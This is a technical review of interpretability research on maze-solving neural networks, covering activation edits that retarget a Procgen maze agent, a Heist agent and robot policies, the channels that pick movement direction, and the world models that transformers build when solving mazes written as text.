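The team's own comparisons also suggest that the edits change where the agent takes the cheese to be. Mini and colleagues called their work conceptually similar to earlier research by Hilton and others, who edited a CoinRun agent to make it blind to certain objects. They also compared it to work by Li and others, who edited how a network trained on the board game Othello represented the board, which changed the moves it predicted. Both of those edits change how the network represents its situation.

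### The team's replies

One of the authors said that an edit changes the agent's motivation if it changes where the agent thinks the cheese is. The author used "cheese-seeking motivation" as shorthand for a part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to some area of the maze, "where that target tracks the cheese when cheese is present". Editing channel 55 changes that target, so by this definition it changes the motivation. The author added that any motivation must eventually reduce to operations that don't look motivational. The author expected this to feel strange the first few times people see it, because they will look inside the network, find a channel that records where the cheese is, and wonder where the motivation is.

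The reduction must be right, and the commenter accepted it. But beliefs also reduce to simple operations, so we can't use the reduction to decide whether channel 55 is a belief or a desire. A heating system has a temperature sensor and a dial, both made of metal and plastic. Holding a candle under the sensor turns the heating off, and so does turning down the dial. We can still tell the two parts apart, because the sensor's reading changes with the room's temperature and the dial's setting doesn't.

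Another reply from the team, apparently Grietzer's, gave an empirical reason. Several channels track the cheese, but the later layers seem to use them under slightly different conditions, so each channel may act as a "perceptual gate" to its own part of the cheese-seeking behavior. Editing channel 42 works only in certain parts of the maze, while editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55. This difference would be odd if the channels were just copies of one record of the cheese's location.

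This is a better argument, but a record of the cheese's position can affect one habit and not another without itself being a motive. The conditions for pursuing the cheese could all be in the later layers. But the cheese's position was only ever useful to the network for reaching the cheese, so training didn't favor keeping a neutral record of it separate from the computations that use it. The question may not have a clear answer for an agent this simple.

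### Would editing beliefs control a smarter agent?

The commenter's second point matters more for safety and doesn't depend on what we call channel 55. The commenter agreed that changing a belief about the cheese can redirect the mouse, but doubted that such edits would dependably control an agent that makes complicated plans. There may be no reliable way to produce a general kind of behavior in such an agent, such as "put the red balls in the blue basket", by editing its beliefs.

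In the maze, belief leads almost directly to behavior, since the mouse just goes where the cheese seems to be. Suppose instead that a household robot wants a full battery and its owner wants it to put the red balls in the blue basket. If the owner makes the robot believe that the charger is in the basket, it may walk to the basket. But it has no reason to bring the balls, and it might send someone else to fetch the charger. To get the right behavior from false beliefs, the owner would have to know what the robot wants and predict how it will plan.

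The commenter thought some other part of an agent might allow dependable control, and would call that part the agent's values. The classic example is a utility function, which scores every outcome. The commenter also noted that agents trained by trial and error might not have one. Even if they do, editing it isn't automatically safe, because a capable planner with slightly wrong values would pursue those values competently.

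The author who replied agreed with the objection about control and thought retargeting was impractical for very capable AI. The two disagreed about what to call channel 55, but neither thought the edit showed how to steer an advanced planner.

### Why one object isn't enough

Suppose an edit sends the mouse to the top left when the real cheese is in the middle. The mouse may still be seeking cheese, with the network representing it as being in the top left, or it may be seeking the top left even though the network represents the cheese's location correctly. The mouse would make the same moves in either case. Ordinarily, an agent with a false belief would discover its mistake on arrival and look elsewhere. But the researchers repeat the edit at every step and the network has no memory, so the mouse can't learn that the cheese isn't there.

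Indirect evidence suggests that the edits change where the agent takes the cheese to be, rather than what it wants. Subtracting the cheese vector has much the same effect as hiding the cheese, which suggests that the later layers respond to a change in these channels as they would to a change in the image. Edited locations, like real cheese, also attract the mouse less when they are far from the top-right path. This fits with the network treating the edited spot as cheese, but it is weak evidence because the mouse may be bad at reaching those places whatever its reason for going.

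Another reader proposed finding the layer where perception ends and planning begins. Subtracting a cheese vector from the input image would erase the yellow pixels. The reader expected subtraction to keep working as long as the layers were only decoding the image, so the layer where it failed would be where the agent had begun to plan.

A failure could have a more mundane explanation than this appealing idea. In later layers each activation depends on more of the image, so a vector computed with the mouse at the start could fail just because the mouse had moved. The team member also recalled good results at only one layer, which is hard to believe for the layers nearer the image, because the subtraction should remove the cheese at least as cleanly there.

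A much more direct test uses two kinds of object. Suppose a blue key lies to the left of an agent and a green key to the right. The agent normally takes the blue key, but after an edit it goes right and takes the green one. A researcher can then swap the keys and apply the same edit again. If the agent now goes left to the green key, the edit has changed which object it pursues. If it goes right again, where the blue key now lies, the edit has changed the location it heads for.

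### An agent with four possible targets

Researchers at the University of Cape Town could run this kind of test on an agent they had trained on Heist, the Procgen game with three keys and a gem. They built a cross-shaped maze without locks, put one object in each of the four arms, and varied the positions between trials. The unedited agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time.

"Redirecting maze-solving neural networks by editing their activations" also reports the effect of adding the same number to every activation in a layer. In conv4a, the last convolutional layer, adding 4.8 made the agent take the green key first in 94% of trials. Subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first in 52%. With the largest changes in either direction, the agent more often failed to collect anything, but it mostly still found its way around.

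This result looks like a changed goal. Adding the same number everywhere gives the agent no information about left or right, and the green key's position varied, so the agent must have used the image to find the key. Other methods, including vectors made the same way as the cheese vector, worked much less well.

The offset is a poor way to choose the agent's goal, because the researchers couldn't tell in advance which number would select which object. In conv2a, the agent took the red key first in 75% of trials after an offset of +0.30, but in the later layer conv4a, selecting the red key required a negative offset. The gem was the hardest object to select from the later layers. The best offset in conv4a sent the agent to it first in only 3% of trials, compared with 12% in conv2a and 50% in conv1a, the first layer. The researchers suggest that an edit to the first layer may bypass the learned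 order because it acts before the network has computed its target.

### How the Heist agent marks its targets

The evidence that the network uses the same channels for all its targets comes from a T-shaped maze. At every step along the same route, the researchers swapped the object at the end of one arm and recorded the activations for all four objects. The correlations between activations for different objects averaged 0.956 in conv3a and 0.931 in conv4a, and only the overall level of the activations differed.

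Maps of individual channels suggested why the level matters. Strongly negative activations followed the corridors and covered the areas the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected an object, the activations around it rose to nearly zero. In one channel of conv4a, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 by the end. The researchers call this *spatial gating*, because the negative regions determine which parts of the maze can attract the agent.

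The researchers tested the mechanism by setting the activations to zero around three of the four arms in the cross-shaped maze. The agent went to the remaining arm in every test, even though the walls were unchanged and it could have walked anywhere. When they shuffled the objects, the agent still avoided the zeroed regions, whichever object was there. Editing 13 of the 32 channels was enough to produce this result every time, and leaving out one of the 13 cut the success rate by up to 25%.

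This edit looks like a change to the agent's map, because its effect stays with the place when the objects move. But the map marks where the agent still has something to do, rather than simply recording walls and keys, so it already depends on what the agent wants. Setting a region of the map to zero makes that region look like one whose object the agent has already collected.

The researchers also describe the negative activations as suppressing future objectives until their turn comes. This is hard to reconcile with the zeroing experiment. If negative values suppressed an objective, setting them to zero should have attracted the agent, but the agent stayed away. The description of negative regions as places still worth visiting fits this result better.

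Spatial gating may also explain the offsets. Early in a game, the agent has yet to visit much of the maze and the activations are strongly negative. Adding a positive number makes them resemble activations from later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. If this is right, the edit that looked most like a changed goal resembles a false belief about how far the game has progressed, and the agent would still be following its old rule of taking the next object in order.

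The explanation is incomplete. If a positive offset moves the agent forward through the game, larger offsets should send it to the red key and then the gem. There is a hint of this in conv2a, where choices of the red key peaked at +0.30 and choices of the gem rose sharply at +0.40. But in conv4a the red key came from a negative offset, which should resemble an earlier stage, if any. The researchers suggest a possible "wraparound effect" but are unsure.

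### What the probes and the sparse autoencoders add

If some layers determine the network's target and others determine its route there, editing the target might not disturb navigation. To look for this division, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the current target and the direction of movement from each layer. Layers whose names begin with "fc" are fully connected and come after the convolutional layers.

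| Accuracy of the probe for | conv1a | conv2a | conv3a | conv4a | fc1 | fc2 | fc3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current target | 20.0% | 96.6% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 76.8% | 20.4% |
| Direction of movement | 25.1% | 42.7% | 63.6% | 51.7% | 62.9% | 67.3% | 21.1% |

The researchers conclude that the network first identifies its target and then turns it into a direction. The probes support the first step well, since they can read the target almost perfectly from conv2a to conv4a. The evidence for the second step is weaker, because accuracy for direction falls between conv3a and conv4a, and its peak in fc2 is less than four points above its value in conv3a. The result for fc3 is also strange, because the probe there does no better than guessing, even though the network must have computed a direction by the time it chooses an action.

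The probe for the whole of conv1a could not identify the current target, but some individual channels in that layer could detect particular objects. Five detected blue keys, another five red keys, and three the gem, all with more than 90% accuracy. The network therefore starts with separate signals for different objects and combines them later. This may be why the first layer was the best place to steer the agent towards the gem.

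The later layers might still have represented the objects separately in a way that individual channels didn't show. One channel can carry several unrelated signals, and a sparse autoencoder can sometimes separate them. The researchers trained five autoencoders on each of two layers, with four times as many features as the layer had channels. The network performed about as well on the reconstructed activations as on the originals, so the autoencoders had lost little of the information it needed.

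Like the channels, the features were shared between objects. Forcing a single feature to different values at one location attracted the agent to different objects. This is evidence against a separate "green key" feature that could be turned up, but it doesn't rule one out, because the autoencoders may have missed it.

Most of the successful edits to single locations in channels or autoencoder features needed values well beyond the 99.9th percentile of what the network normally produces. These edits show how later layers respond to extreme inputs, which may not be how the agent ordinarily chooses a target. The researchers have a similar worry about the offsets. Setting activations to zero is better evidence, because zero is within the normal range and the network produces values near it whenever the agent collects something.

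### Separating the object from its location in a robot

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) has come closest to editing the choice of object and the object's apparent location separately within one network. Its experiments use MolmoAct2, a model that takes camera images, a written instruction and the state of a robot arm, and outputs the arm's next movements.

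The researchers placed two objects at opposite ends of a table and told the robot to pick up one of them. Without changing the images or the instruction, they copied in activations from a run in which the model was aiming for the other object. This redirected the arm when they did it at any of three places:

- the activations for the noun in the instruction, in layer 3, which represent which object to look for
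- the activations for part of the camera image, in layer 7, which represent where each object appears
- the activations from which the model reads out its actions, in layer 23, which represent the position the arm should reach

They then looked for a small set of features at each place that would have most of the same effect. They compared a sparse autoencoder, which gives each feature one direction in the space of activations, with a block-sparse featurizer, which gives each feature up to three dimensions. The extra dimensions let a single feature represent something like a position in space. The researchers added features to a set until it reproduced at least 75% of the effect of copying all the activations, then removed any unnecessary ones.

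Each set then faced a test on which the researchers had not selected it. They tried the noun edits with the two objects in swapped positions, the image edits with an instruction to pick up the other object, and the position edits with a new pair of objects. The measure was

R = 100 × (s · p) / (p · p)

where p is how far the planned endpoint of the arm's movement shifts when the researchers copy all the activations, and s is how far it shifts when they edit only the chosen features. If full copying moves the endpoint 20 cm to the left, and the smaller edit moves it 16 cm to the left and 5 cm forward, R is 80%. The 5 cm makes no difference, because R counts only movement along the line of the original shift.

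| What the edit changes | Type of feature | Average number of features | Average R on new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object to look for | Block-sparse | 2.15 | 83.8% |
| Which object to look for | Sparse autoencoder | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Where the objects appear | Block-sparse | 20.40 | 84.6% |
| Where the objects appear | Sparse autoencoder | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Where the arm should go | Block-sparse | 1.00 | 99.7% |
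| Where the arm should go | Sparse autoencoder | 1.00 | 98.2% |

The noun edits pass the swap test. If an edit redirects the arm from a banana on the left to an apple on the right, the same edit sends it left when the apple is on the left, as we'd expect if the edit changed the goal. The image edits behave like a changed belief about location, because they send the arm to the wrong place whichever object the instruction names.

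The position edits are harder to assess. Editing one feature was enough to reproduce almost the whole effect, even with new objects. But the objects were always at opposite ends of the table, so an edit that only moved the reach from one end to the other would score well. These results don't show that editing the feature can send the arm to an arbitrary point.

These scores cover only the first movements the model planned. To test a full task, the researchers used only the noun edits and kept each edit in place while the robot moved and received new images. The instruction was to pick up one object and put it in a basket, and the positions of the objects and the basket changed randomly between trials. With the block-sparse features, the robot went for the substituted object in all 60 trials and got it into the basket in 93.3% of them. With the autoencoder features, it went for that object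 in 88.3% of trials and completed the task in 75.0%. In the hardest of the six cases, it completed the task in 8 out of 10 trials with the block-sparse features and 4 out of 10 with the autoencoder features.

The image and position edits would be harder to maintain throughout a task, because the relevant parts of the image move and the right correction changes with the arm's position. The noun edit has neither problem. It changes which object the robot seeks, and it carried over to new layouts without adjustment, which supports part of the commenter's argument about control. The behavior is also close to the commenter's example of putting red balls in a blue basket. But the robot was following a short instruction with skills it already had, so the result is weak evidence about agents that make elaborate plans of their own.

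The noun edit can also be described as giving the model a false belief. Training taught the model to do what the instruction asks, and the edit makes it act as though the instruction had named a different object. Its general tendency to follow instructions is unchanged. The researchers could have had much the same effect by typing "apple" instead of "banana". The swap test can show that an edit follows an object instead of a place, but it can't show that the edit has affected whatever makes the robot obey instructions.

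### Redirecting the movement itself

An edit can also send an agent somewhere new without changing how it represents the object or its location. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them*, Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026) worked with robot policies that keep reaching for the wrong object even though they can make the right movement. These policies refine random noise into a series of arm movements over several steps. At each step, the researchers add a fixed set of numbers to the activations that produce the movements. The policy's weights and its representation of the image and instruction stay the same.

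The new target comes from outside, for instance from a person who clicks on the right object. The researchers measure beforehand how each available edit moves the gripper, so that they can choose one that shifts it from where it would go to where it should go. If the gripper would end up 10 cm too far right and an edit at strength 1 moves it 4 cm left, the simplest version of the method applies that edit at strength 2.5, provided this is below the allowed maximum.

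For one policy, the method raised the success rate from 5.3% to 20.6% on a set of difficult simulated tasks, and from 26.4% to 33.1% on another benchmark. On a real robot arm, the average score rose from 32% to 79%. In the simulated tests, the simulator gave the method the exact positions of the objects. Gökmen and colleagues also show mathematically that their edits only change how likely the policy is to make movements it could already make. The arm can go to a different object without any change in how the policy interprets the scene or the instruction.

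An oversized edit to channel 55 could work partly in this way, though the resampling results make it unlikely to be the whole explanation.

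## How does the network turn a target into moves?

A few channels near the end of the network indicate which way the mouse should go, and the final layers turn these signals into action probabilities. Seven convolutional layers follow the cheese-tracking channels. Somewhere in those layers, the network computes which corridor leads to the target, but nobody appears to have traced how.

### How far information can travel

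At the edited layer, each activation depends on a window of the image about 16 maze squares wide, so in a 25×25 maze, the activations around the mouse's starting square carry no information about cheese in the top-right corner.

The seven remaining convolutions, three on the 16×16 grid and four on the coarser 8×8 grid, extend this reach. Together with the step that halves the grid, they can carry a signal a little under 20 squares in any direction. In a 25×25 maze, the top-right corner is 24 columns and 24 rows from the mouse's starting square. An edit to channel 55 at that corner therefore can't change the last convolutional layer's activations at the mouse's position when the mouse is at the start, so only the fully connected layers can combine the edit with information about where the mouse is. The signal from real cheese can just cross the maze because it passes through all 15 convolutional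 layers.

These limits don't account for the walls. A route from corner to corner takes at least 48 steps, and usually more because the corridors wind. A signal that moved along the corridor from one grid position to the next would usually pass through all the network's layers before it reached the end.

A network of fixed depth could handle long routes by processing every part of the maze at once. For example, one activation could record that the left edge of its patch connects to the top edge. A later layer could combine neighboring records into ones that cover longer stretches of corridor. The network also only has to choose the next move, so it can leave a distant fork unresolved until the mouse gets closer, as long as the current corridor is the right one.

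In *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth*, Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues (2021) measured how much depth helps networks solve mazes. They trained convolutional networks with 8 to 44 layers to mark the route between two squares in mazes of 9×9, 11×11 and 13×13 squares, and counted an answer as correct only if every pixel was right. Deeper networks generally did better, and larger mazes were harder at the same depth. Eight layers are enough for information to cross the smallest mazes and 12 for the largest, yet accuracy kept rising beyond 20 layers.

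The researchers also tried filters with more widely spaced sampling points, which cover more of the maze per layer. On the smallest mazes, accuracy rose from 75.6% with 8 layers to 90.6% with 12 and 95.0% with 20. So a network with access to the whole maze still needs more layers to find the route.

By this standard, the maze agent is shallow, with 15 convolutional layers for mazes of up to 25×25 squares. These results make it unlikely that the agent computes the complete route in every large maze. But they don't set a limit on what the agent can do, because choosing the next move is easier than marking a whole route without an error.

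### Channels that point up or right

The 2023 follow-up study that tested the mouse with cheese in the bottom-right corner also looked for the parts of the network that choose a direction. The experimenter made two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the mouse had to go up to get the cheese in one and right in the other. A part of the network with the same activations in both mazes can't explain why the moves differ.

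Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer had very different activations in the two mazes. The experimenter rotated both mazes to get eight versions and added up the channel's activations in each. The sum was about 36 in the two versions where the path to the cheese led up, and at most 10.4 in the other six. High activations appeared only around the mouse's position. Channel 73 behaved almost the same way for paths that led right.

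The experimenter then tested the channels at the decision squares of random 25×25 mazes, keeping only cases where the channel's sum was above 30. The table shows the results for channel 73.

| Position of the cheese | Cheese was to the right | Top-right corner was to the right | Mouse went right |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the training region | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| Elsewhere | 33% | 67% | 98% |

"To the right" here means that the path to the cheese or corner starts by going right. The mouse went the way the channel indicated equally often whether the cheese was inside or outside the training region, but when the cheese was outside, this usually led the mouse to the corner instead. Channel 121 gave a similar result. When it was high, the mouse went up in about 95% of mazes with cheese outside the training region, usually without finding it.

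A crude compass rule can't easily explain the result for the training region. Cheese there is generally up and to the right of the fork, and so is the corner, so the compass direction is little help in predicting which exit leads to the cheese. The channel must reflect something about the walls. Part of its accuracy may come from the forks being closer to the target in these mazes, which the experimenter didn't control for.

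The other group is weaker evidence of route-finding. When channel 73 was high, moving right always led to either the cheese or the corner, but from most decision squares every exit except the way back leads to one of the two.

To find out whether channel 121 affects the mouse, the experimenter set the channel to zero and reran the mouse in the 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse's success rate rose from 40% to 52%. In 15.7% of the mazes, it reached cheese it had previously missed, and in 3.5% it missed cheese it had previously reached. The experimenter had predicted an improvement, because a signal to go up is rarely useful when the cheese is at the bottom.

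This is good evidence that the channel pushes the mouse upward. It doesn't show that the channel is the main cause of goal misgeneralization, since weakening any upward push should help in mazes like these. The mouse still missed the cheese in almost half of those mazes.

### Do the channels vote?

The experimenter suggested that the network contains many components that each push toward a particular move, and that the final layers add up these pushes. Some components respond to the path to the cheese and others to the path to the corner, and the mouse takes whichever path gets the stronger total push. If so, explaining why the goal misgeneralizes means explaining why some components respond to the path to the corner. The experimenter's "wild guess" was that the mouse first learned to go to the corner, then learned about the cheese, and training never fully removed the earlier habit.

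The ten channels that differed most between the original two mazes and their rotations seemed to have simple meanings:

| Apparent meaning | Channels in the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|
| Up | 71, 121 |
| Right | 73 |
| Down | 17, 123 |
| Left | 80, 112 |
| Up or left | 35 |
| Up or right | 7 |
| Down or left | 21 |

Channel 7 here is unrelated to the cheese-tracking channel 7, which is in an earlier layer. The experimenter checked only channels 121 and 73 on random mazes, so the meanings given to the other channels are based on eight images.

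If the final layers add up many pushes, silencing the strongest should often change where the mouse goes. In one of the original mazes, the experimenter zeroed the 16 channels that seemed most important. The mouse's preferred directions changed a lot, but it still headed for the cheese instead of the corner. The experimenter concluded that the information is spread over many channels.

That may be right, but zeroing the 16 channels is a poor test of the voting account. The channels probably included some that pushed towards the cheese and some that pushed elsewhere, and removing votes from both sides needn't change the winner. Zero is also an unnatural value for some channels, such as channel 7, which normally sums to between about 20 and 55. It would be more informative to test many mazes and silence only the channels that push for one move.

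The results for high values of channels 73 and 121 are also some evidence against a close contest between the cheese and the corner. If components for the two targets often disagreed in the last convolutional layer, one channel would be unlikely to predict the move 98% of the time. Earlier layers may have mostly determined the choice by then, with the direction channels only reflecting it. But the sum may also exceed 30 mainly in mazes where the components happen to agree.

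Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, examined how a simplified agent for the same game chooses its actions. In their network, each layer multiplies two filter outputs together instead of setting negative numbers to zero. This lets them rewrite any output of a layer exactly as

Q(x) = λ₁(f₁ · x)² + λ₂(f₂ · x)² + …

where x is the layer's input, each f is a pattern the layer responds to, and each λ gives the strength and sign of that pattern's effect. If an action had two patterns with λ₁ = 3 and λ₂ = −1, and the input matched them with strengths 2 and 1, the output would be 3 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 11.

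Many patterns contributed to each action in the final fully connected layer, but one was much stronger than the rest. With only the strongest pattern kept for each action, the agent still solved nearly all its mazes. When Oozeer and colleagues silenced the last convolutional layer, the agent still solved mazes but took more steps, so it could get most of what it needed from earlier layers through the connections that bypass that layer. They also found filters that detect cheese, but they didn't trace how the network combines the cheese's position with the walls.

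### Regularities of the maze generator

Clear direction channels may exist only because the mazes are so regular. The generator carves each maze out of a lattice of cells, so if we number the rows and columns from zero, every square with two even coordinates is open and every square with two odd coordinates is a wall. Only the other squares, about half the grid, vary between mazes.

The mouse can turn only at squares whose coordinates are both even. Every other open square connects two of these, so the mouse can only continue or go back there. In a 13×13 maze, 48 of the 97 open squares are connecting squares. A square's position alone therefore rules out two of the four directions at almost half of the open squares.

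The walls also constrain each other. For example, square (2, 0) is always open and lies on the edge of the maze, so it has at most three neighbors. If (1, 0) and (2, 1) are walls, then (3, 0) must be open, because otherwise (2, 0) would be cut off. A network can learn many such regularities without learning anything about routes in general.

The experimenter who found the direction channels wondered whether the network has separate circuits for vertical and horizontal connecting squares, and whether a less regular maze would produce a clear "go up" channel at all. Nobody seems to have tested either idea. Mazes with open areas or walls in unusual places could show how much the channels depend on the lattice, but a failure might only mean that the images are too different from those the network was trained on.

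### Finding a path by ruling out dead ends

Because the mazes have no loops, a simple method called dead-end filling can solve them. It blocks any open square that has only one open neighbor, unless that square is the start or the target, and repeats this until nothing changes. If a corridor has a side branch three squares long, the method blocks the last square of the branch, then the middle one, then the one next to the corridor. At the end, only the path between the start and the target remains.

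This method suits a convolutional network because each decision depends only on a square and its immediate neighbors, and the network can shorten every dead end at the same time. The number of rounds depends on the length of the longest dead end, not the length of the path. Kruskal's algorithm, which generates the mazes, tends to produce many short dead ends, so even a few rounds would remove many wrong turns.

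Some networks learn something very close to dead-end filling. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) studied a convolutional network that applies the same layers repeatedly, for as many rounds as the user chooses. Earlier researchers had trained it on 9×9 mazes. With 3,000 rounds, it solved every loop-free test maze of up to 99×99 squares, provided the start was a dead end, as in training. Its output matched dead-end filling's in 98.8% of 143,000 mazes, some of them with loops. Dead-end filling can't remove loops, and the network also left them in its answer.

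The network no longer matched dead-end filling when the start had more than one open neighbor. Its accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, although dead-end filling would have solved these mazes too. A network can therefore match a general method almost perfectly on one kind of test and still depend on an incidental feature of its training data. Knutson and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization may explain the failures.

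This kind of path-finding takes very few parameters but many steps. In *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models*, Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026) trained a model with 18 parameters on 1,000 solved 30×30 mazes. The model starts by marking every open square as part of the path, then unmarks one dead-end square at a time, using only the 3×3 block of squares around it. It solved all 1,000 test mazes, taking up to 290 updates per maze.

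In *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026) trained a network of about 10,000 parameters in which each grid cell communicates only with its neighbors. Activity first spread along every corridor, and then waves travelled back from the dead ends and removed them. The network solved every test maze, but the researchers let it run for 300 steps on 13×13 mazes and 13,000 steps on 201×201 mazes. Because cells update at random times, these numbers overstate how many steps the method itself needs.

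Spitznagel and Keuper (2026) note in *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* that information can cross a grid in fewer steps if each filter covers a wider area. The maze agent's shrinking grid has a similar effect and makes good use of few layers, but one position then covers squares on both sides of a wall, so the network has to use different channels to keep them apart.

*NeuralSolver* (2024) describes another network that applies the same layers repeatedly. This network seems to work inward from the dead ends, and it could predict the next move without finding the whole path. The maze agent might likewise avoid solving the whole maze by removing only short dead ends, then choosing the remaining exit that points most nearly towards its target. If so, it would go wrong mainly at forks where the wrong branch is long. Researchers could check this by comparing the lengths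 of the wrong branches at forks where the agent succeeds and forks where it fails.

### What remains untraced in the maze agent

None of this shows that the maze agent fills dead ends. Mini and colleagues wrote in their blog post that they didn't yet deeply understand how the later layers use any of the cheese-tracking channels, and no later work seems to have explained this. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the planning mechanism of a network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban, but that network plans over repeated steps. A useful first experiment on the maze agent would be to edit channel 55 and check whether the direction signals in channels 121 and 73 follow the edited target.

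Without such a trace, it's unclear why retargeting fails in much of the maze. One possibility is that the network starts ruling out dead ends in its first eight convolutional layers, before the edit takes effect. A side corridor without cheese would then already count as a dead end when a researcher put a target in it. Putting real cheese in the corridor would prevent this, which could help explain why moving the cheese works better than any edit. Another possibility is that the later layers learned fewer wall patterns for targets far from the top right.

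It's also unclear whether the network's method would count as a general search. Dead-end filling works for any target in a loop-free maze, but it doesn't generate or compare candidate plans. If the agent used a complete version of it, researchers could send the agent anywhere by marking a new target early enough, even though the method would by definition be a goal-conditioned heuristic. Mazes with loops would be a useful test because, when both branches of a fork lead to the cheese, a search for the shortest route favors the shorter branch, while dead-end filling gives no basis for choosing it.

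## What do maze-solving transformers represent, and can that be edited?

Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, record which squares connect to which when they solve written mazes. Researchers can change the route a transformer writes by editing that record. Finding a route requires both a map and a target, and these experiments edit the map instead of the target edited in the mouse experiments.

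The researchers who began this work were looking for a search process inside transformers. In their project proposal, *Understanding Search and Goal Representations in Transformers*, they say they believe robust maze-solving "requires some kind of internal search process". A project page, *Understanding Search in Transformers*, lists retargeting that process among the aims. But a written maze includes its target square, so anyone can redirect the network by typing a different one. Editing the map is a better test of what the network does with its inputs.

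### A maze written as text

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, made each square of the maze a single token. Each maze has four parts: a list of connections between neighboring squares, the origin, the target and the path. A 2×2 maze might look like this:

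(0,0)–(0,1); (1,1)–(0,1); (1,0)–(1,1); origin (0,0); target (1,0); path (0,0) (0,1) (1,1) (1,0)

The connections come in random order. In a test, the network receives everything except the path. It then writes the path one square at a time, and can include illegal moves.

The network has a list of numbers for each token, and every layer updates these lists. Attention heads in each layer copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. For example, a head could copy the identity of the target to the token for the latest square of the path, where the network chooses the next square.

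### Reaching the target through walls

Ivanitskiy and colleagues focused on two networks. The smaller one, with 1.2 million parameters and 6 layers, learned from mazes whose corridors never fork. The larger one, with 9.6 million parameters and 12 layers, learned from branching mazes. The table shows how well both networks solved new mazes.

| Network | Test mazes | Reached the target | Obeyed the walls | Wrote exactly the right path |
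|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 6×6, no forks | 87.1% | 54.3% | 38.3% |
| Smaller | 6×6, branching | 94.5% | 37.5% | 24.2% |
| Larger | 6×6, branching | 99.2% | 84.0% | 82.4% |
| Larger | 7×7, branching | 98.4% | 29.7% | 29.3% |

On branching mazes, which were unlike its training set, the smaller network reached the target in 94.5% of runs but followed a path that crossed no walls in only 37.5%. So in at least 57% of runs, it reached the target by a path that crossed walls.

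The smaller network's failures look more like those of a rule that heads for the target and gives the walls too little weight than those of a working search with an accurate map. Such a search would reject any route that ran into a wall, so its failures should be routes that are too long or stop short. The network may not even be heading for the target. Every path in the training text ends with the target, so a network can learn to write the target last without finding a way there. The networks' outputs often consisted of an invalid path followed by the target.

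The smaller network's lack of training on forks doesn't fully explain its errors, because it also broke the rules in almost half of the mazes without forks, where it only had to pick a direction at the start and follow the corridor. The researchers suggest that the short lists of connections in 6×6 mazes may have been unfamiliar to it. The larger network also often broke the rules in 7×7 mazes, which were larger than the 6×6 regions its training mazes had filled. It still nearly always reached the target, but its paths stayed within the walls less than a third of the time.

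A network could also search correctly over a faulty map, and the path alone can't rule this out.

### Reading the maze from one token

To look for a map, Ivanitskiy and colleagues trained linear probes on the numbers for the last token before the path. They used a separate probe for each side of each square. A probe predicts a wall if

R · p > 0.5

where R is the token's list of numbers and p is the list of weights that the probe has learned. If R were (2, 1) and p were (0.4, −0.1), the result would be 0.7, so the probe would predict a wall.

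In the larger network, the probes could reconstruct most of the maze from this one token. They worked best at layer 2, so the network gathers the map early and has ten layers left to use it. The researchers also trained many other networks, and the best maze solvers among them had maps that probes could read with more than 90% accuracy, again usually at layer 2.

A probe could get some of that accuracy by giving the same answers for every maze. The squares of a 6×6 maze have 144 sides, of which 24 lie on the outer edge and are always walls. If the maze has no loops, 70 of the other 120 are open. A probe that always answered "wall" at the edge and "open" elsewhere would be right 65% of the time. Accuracy above 90% is far better than this and is hard to explain unless the token carries information about the particular maze.

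The larger network's map became more accurate at about the same time in training as its maze-solving improved most sharply. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the network uses the map. Some other networks solved mazes well without a map that linear probes could read.

The smaller network had no clear map of this kind, but it did have an "adjacency head", an attention head that follows legal moves. As the network writes the path, this head attends mostly to squares one legal step away and much less to adjacent squares behind a wall. It could do this by looking up the current square in the list of connections, without a map of the whole maze. In a corridor without forks, this lookup and a way to avoid turning back are enough once the network has set off in the right direction. Choosing that direction needs more information, because the corridor can lead both ways from the origin, and the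 network got the first step right in only 71.5% of 6×6 mazes without forks. The network also often went through walls, so other parts of it must sometimes outweigh the adjacency head.

### How Stan and Terry store connections

Researchers struggled to change the path by editing activations along the directions that linear probes had found. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, had more success with sparse autoencoders. They trained new networks on mazes without loops and studied two of the best, Stan (which solved 96.6% of mazes) and Terry (94.3%). Both have 6 layers and about 19 million parameters.

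Stan and Terry represent the order of tokens differently. Stan learned a separate list of numbers for each token position. Terry uses rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on how far apart two tokens are.

Each connection takes up four tokens: a square, a connecting symbol, another square and a semicolon. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's copy information to the semicolon from the two squares, which are one and three tokens back. The numbers representing the semicolon, which began much the same for every connection, then indicate which two squares are connected.

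Stan's heads divide this work by the position of the squares. If we colored the maze like a chessboard, every connection would join a white square to a black one. One head mostly copies squares of one color and the other two mostly copy squares of the other, so the two ends of a connection reach the semicolon through different heads. Terry's heads divide the work less regularly.

Spies and colleagues next trained a sparse autoencoder on each network's activations after the first layer. Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions did not affect the networks' behavior, so the autoencoder's features had captured the information that the later layers need. To find which features corresponded to a given connection, they trained decision trees to predict, from the features at a semicolon, whether the semicolon followed that connection.

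In Terry, a single feature represents each connection. In Stan, two features do, one specific to that connection and one shared by all connections. This may be why editing along a probe's direction failed in networks that encode position as Stan does, because a single direction would disturb both features at once.

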